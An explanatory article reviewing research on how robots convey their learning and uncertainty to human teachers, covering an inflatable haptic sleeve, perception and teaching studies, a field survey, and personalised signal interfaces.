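To estimate its uncertainty, the robot trains several copies of its control policy, the rule that turns its current situation into an action. According to Losey's 2025 review of the lab's work, the robot compares the actions the copies would take at its current position. It counts as confident if the actions are similar and unsure if they diverge. The copies tend to diverge where demonstrations are missing, because each one fills the gap differently. But if the teacher demonstrated something badly, all the copies may learn the same mistake, leaving the sleeve slack.

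The robot expresses its uncertainty as a percentage u and sets the air pressure in the sleeve, in pounds per square inch (psi), to

pressure = 1 + 2 × (u / 100)

The pressure in the sleeve rises with the robot's uncertainty, from 1 psi at 0 percent to 2.2 psi at 60 percent and 3 psi at 100 percent. The sleeve takes 0.72 seconds to inflate from 1 to 3 psi and 0.18 seconds to deflate back to 1 psi. Heat-sealed seams divide it into small squares, which limit the air it holds and give it a texture the fingers can feel.

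### How small a difference people can feel

In the first perception test, ten people sat behind a curtain, wearing hearing protection, and felt a sleeve wrapped around a pipe. They felt two pressures one after the other and said which was higher. One was always 2 psi and the other, P, was between 1.5 and 2.5 psi. The researchers fitted a curve to the share of answers that picked P as the higher pressure:

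share = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(P − 2)))

With everyone's answers combined, k was 4.678. The *just noticeable difference* is the pressure difference at which people pick the higher pressure 75 percent of the time. On this curve it is ln 3 / k, or 0.235 psi. The ten people's individual values averaged 0.228 psi. Dividing that by the reference pressure of 2 psi gives a *Weber fraction* of 11.4 percent, similar to the figures for other touch devices.

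The sleeve's scale spans 2 psi, so a difference of 0.228 psi corresponds to about 11 percentage points of uncertainty. According to the fitted curve, people would correctly distinguish 60 percent uncertainty from 50 percent about 72 percent of the time. For the least sensitive participant, the noticeable difference was 0.444 psi, or 22 percentage points.

A follow-up test gave a higher mean of 0.310 psi, a Weber fraction of 15.5 percent. It covered nine people, after the researchers excluded two because of technical problems and one who did no better than guessing. The paper's abstract gives only the 11.4 percent figure. People in the follow-up also spent about 25 seconds on each pair of pressures, which is more time than someone has while moving a robot arm through a task.

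Both tests used a reference pressure of 2 psi. If the smallest difference people notice grows in proportion to the pressure, as it often does in touch, it would be about 0.34 psi at the top of the scale, or 17 percentage points. The sleeve would then be least precise when the robot was most unsure. That matters little if the teacher only has to know whether the robot needs help, as in the first teaching study.

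### Teaching with one signal

Ten people taught a UR-10 arm three tasks that involved moving objects around a table and drawers. The researchers had trained the arm on expert demonstrations but left out either the start or the end of each task, so they knew where it should be unsure. Each person guided the arm through the whole task once, looking for the part where it was unsure, and then demonstrated only that part again. They did this with the sleeve on the arm, with the same kind of display lying on the table, and with a screen that showed the uncertainty as a percentage.

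People spent less time on the second demonstration with the sleeve than with either alternative, and the robot's uncertainty fell further afterwards. They also found the right segment more reliably with the sleeve than with the display on the table. The sleeve had no significant advantage over the screen in finding the segment (p = .287), though with only ten participants, this doesn't show that the two were equally good.

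The poor results with the table display suggest that the signal's location matters at least as much as the use of touch. Teachers had to take a hand off the arm to feel the display, much as they had to look away to read the screen. The researchers didn't test a sound or a light on the arm, either of which would also leave both hands free. They measured improvement by the fall in the robot's own uncertainty rather than by whether it then did the task correctly.

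### Teaching with three signals

A single pressure can show that the robot needs help but not what it needs help with. The longer paper addresses this with separately controlled rings, which the researchers tried in two layouts. In the *local* layout, each signal has its own place along the arm. In the *global* layout, all three signals sit side by side, and the arm carries several identical sets so that a teacher can feel all three with one grip.

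In a perception test, ten people felt three pressure signals, two at 2 psi and one at 2.75 psi, and had to identify the different one. They were right 96.25 percent of the time when the signals were spread over a metre and 92.71 percent when they were side by side. Each answer took 15 seconds with the spread-out layout and 12 seconds with the side-by-side one. The researchers had chosen a pressure gap that everyone should be able to feel. It equals 37.5 percentage points of uncertainty, so the high accuracy doesn't mean that people could distinguish three similar levels.

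Twelve other people then guided a Franka Emika arm through a pretend welding job, with lasers marking the weld. At different stages, the arm signalled them to pay attention to its height, its distance from the table's edge or its orientation. Each person first did the job without feedback, and the researchers measured how much closer people came to the ideal motion with each type of signal.

The global layout was faster than a screen, but people's demonstrations improved by about the same amount with both (p = .769). The abstract's statement that people gave better demonstrations with touch than with visual feedback is therefore true for one signal but not for three. Eight people preferred the global layout, four the screen and none the local layout. The local layout had been more accurate than the global one in the perception test, but demonstrations improved less with it because people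 had to keep moving their hands to check each signal.

The researchers decided at random when the arm would ask about each feature. The study therefore shows how well people can follow three signals while guiding an arm, but it doesn't test whether a robot can work out which feature it needs help with.

### The survey of the field

In their 2023 survey of how robots communicate their learning (published in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in 2025), Habibian and colleagues argue that researchers who study learning algorithms and those who study interfaces have mostly worked separately. They organize the field by what a robot communicates, how it does so, and how this affects the person and the robot.

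Within explicit communication, they distinguish two ways to make what a robot has learned understandable to a person. *Pre-hoc* methods build the robot's knowledge out of readable parts from the start, so that it might learn to open a door as a sequence of reaching for it, turning the handle and pulling. *Post-hoc* methods let the robot learn in the usual way and then extract a summary, such as the few moments in a task where a wrong move would have the worst consequences. The readable parts can be simpler than the behaviour they represent, and the summary can leave out something important.

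The survey recommends matching an interface's signal to the information it conveys. A planned path is continuous and detailed, so it suits a visual display, while an occasional warning suits sound or touch. Adding channels doesn't always help, and Habibian and his co-authors cite research in which poorly combined signals confused people and reduced their trust. They report that communication generally improves teaching and trust, but avoid claiming that it always increases trust, partly because studies define trust differently.

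The survey leaves open how much information a robot should give its teacher. A simple signal is quick to read but leaves out most of what the robot has learned, while a detailed one can overload the teacher. Communication also conflicts with efficient learning, because a robot that needs less help gives its teacher fewer chances to see what it knows. The survey also calls for standard interfaces so researchers can compare methods more easily.

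Another problem is measuring what the teacher understands during the teaching. Most studies, including those from Habibian's lab, rely heavily on questionnaires afterwards. Eye tracking and brain recordings could provide faster measurements, but someone who looks at the robot's goal hasn't necessarily understood what the robot has learned.

### The chair study

The survey ends with a new experiment in which 12 people taught a Franka Emika arm to put the legs on a simple chair. The arm started with too few expert examples to do the job properly. Whenever people saw it going wrong, they could stop it and move it to the right position, and it retrained on the correction. As with the sleeve, the arm estimated its uncertainty by comparing several copies of its policy, but here it reported only whether it was confident.

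Everyone taught the arm under three conditions, in varying order, and the arm's learning was back at its starting point each time:

- **Implicit:** people had only the arm's motion to go by.
- **Screen:** a monitor showed a simulated arm and coloured spheres at the positions it planned to reach, green where it was confident and red where it was unsure.
- **Augmented reality and touch:** a headset displayed the planned positions in the room itself, and an inflatable wristband squeezed when the arm approached one it was unsure about.

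People misread which leg the arm was working on 35 percent of the time with motion alone, and gave a correction for a different leg. This never happened with either explicit display. The arm's positioning errors after teaching were also smaller with the screen than with motion alone (p < .05), and smallest with the headset and wristband (p < .001 against both other conditions).

People nonetheless gave the screen the highest preference ratings, and several complained that the headset was heavy and uncomfortable. They rated both displays easier to interpret than motion alone. Only the screen scored significantly higher than motion alone for trust and for how well the robot seemed to learn.

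The spheres and the headset markers probably explain most of the drop in misreadings, because they showed people where the arm was about to go. That told people about the robot's plan, not its uncertainty. The study can't separate the effects of the headset and the wristband, since nobody used one without the other. The arm in the implicit condition didn't choose its motions to inform people, as a robot does when it asks Habibian's revealing questions, so the 35 percent figure is little guide to how well such motions can communicate.

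### When a signal isn't worth its cost

Losey writes that the lab's experiments mostly support communication, but he describes two exceptions. A signal isn't worth the effort designers spend creating it and users spend interpreting it if it could improve performance only negligibly, or if the person struggles to understand it.

He bases this on Sagheb and colleagues' finding that a robot can sometimes help its team more by hiding its abilities. A simplified version of their example shows why timing matters. A person and a robot jointly control a position on a line, starting at 0.6, and have five moves. Ending at 0 earns 1 point and ending at 2 earns 2 points. On each move, the person can shift the position by 0.2 and the robot by 0.1. A capable robot can push either way, but a limited one can only push towards 0. The person thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the robot is capable.

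If both players head for 0, they are certain to score 1 point. If they try for 2 instead, a capable robot shows that it is capable by pushing that way, and they get there in time. With a limited robot, the person has to notice the problem and turn back. Someone who notices within two moves can still reach 0, so the attempt averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. Someone who needs three moves is too late, so the average is only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A capable robot should therefore show its ability to a quick learner but not to a slow one. With more moves, the slow learner would have time to benefit too.

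In the study with a real arm, people correctly identified the robot's type 75 percent of the time when it was transparent and 48 percent when it wasn't. They still scored higher with the robot that hid its type, partly because of how points were awarded. People gained 0.5 points for choosing the same block as the robot and lost 0.5 for choosing a different one, while each taller block added only 0.1. A robot that always picked the same kind of block was easy to match, whether or not people knew what it was capable of.

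These results apply less directly to a haptic sleeve. Sagheb's transparent robot had to use some of its moves to communicate, whereas a sleeve can inflate without changing the arm's path. People still have to make an effort to interpret the signal, as the local layout of rings showed. Kinesthetic teaching also often lasts long enough for a person to learn what a signal means, unless they only want to correct one small mistake.

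### Fitting signals to the person

The sleeve uses the same scale for everyone, even though some people in the perception tests were several times more sensitive than others. The lab has since looked for ways to adapt signals to each user. Christie and Losey (2023), in *LIMIT*, have an interface learn from scratch which signal to give for each piece of hidden information. Losey's review gives the quantity that this approach tries to maximize:

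I(a; θ | x) = H(a | x) − H(a | x, θ)

Here a is the person's action, θ is what the robot has learned and x is the current situation. H measures unpredictability in bits, so the formula measures how much knowing what the robot has learned helps predict the person's action.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to need help with grasping a cup or with placing it, and a person demonstrates one or the other. If they always demonstrate the part the robot needs, the score is 1 bit. If they do so 80 percent of the time, it is about 0.28 bits, and if they ignore the signal, it is 0. But someone who always demonstrates the wrong part also scores 1 bit, so a high score alone doesn't prove that people have understood the signal.

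In an online study of LIMIT, 37 people became better at inferring the hidden information and reported understanding the interface better. But learning a signal system from nothing takes repeated interactions, and the result may seem arbitrary to the user. *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors* (Christie, Nemlekar and Losey, 2024) therefore starts from properties that people expect. For example, a larger change in the hidden information should produce a larger change in the signal, as it already does with the sleeve's pressure scale.

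The Purdue partnership has also made the hardware adjustable. *A Modular Haptic Display with Reconfigurable Signals for Personalized Information Transfer* (Alvarez Valdivia, Christie and colleagues, 2025) describes an inflatable finger ring that can vary its pressure, its rhythm or the area it presses on. Users switch between these by reconnecting air tubes, and an algorithm recommends a setup for each person and task. Thirteen people made fewer errors with the recommended setup and found its feedback more helpful. Different people did best with different setups, and they didn't always prefer the recommended one, so letting users choose may not give the best results.

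The finger ring is worn, and so is the kind of device the original sleeve was meant to make unnecessary. According to Losey's review, displays on the robot seem better suited to teaching than worn ones, but none of these studies compared the sleeve directly with a ring, wristband or headset.
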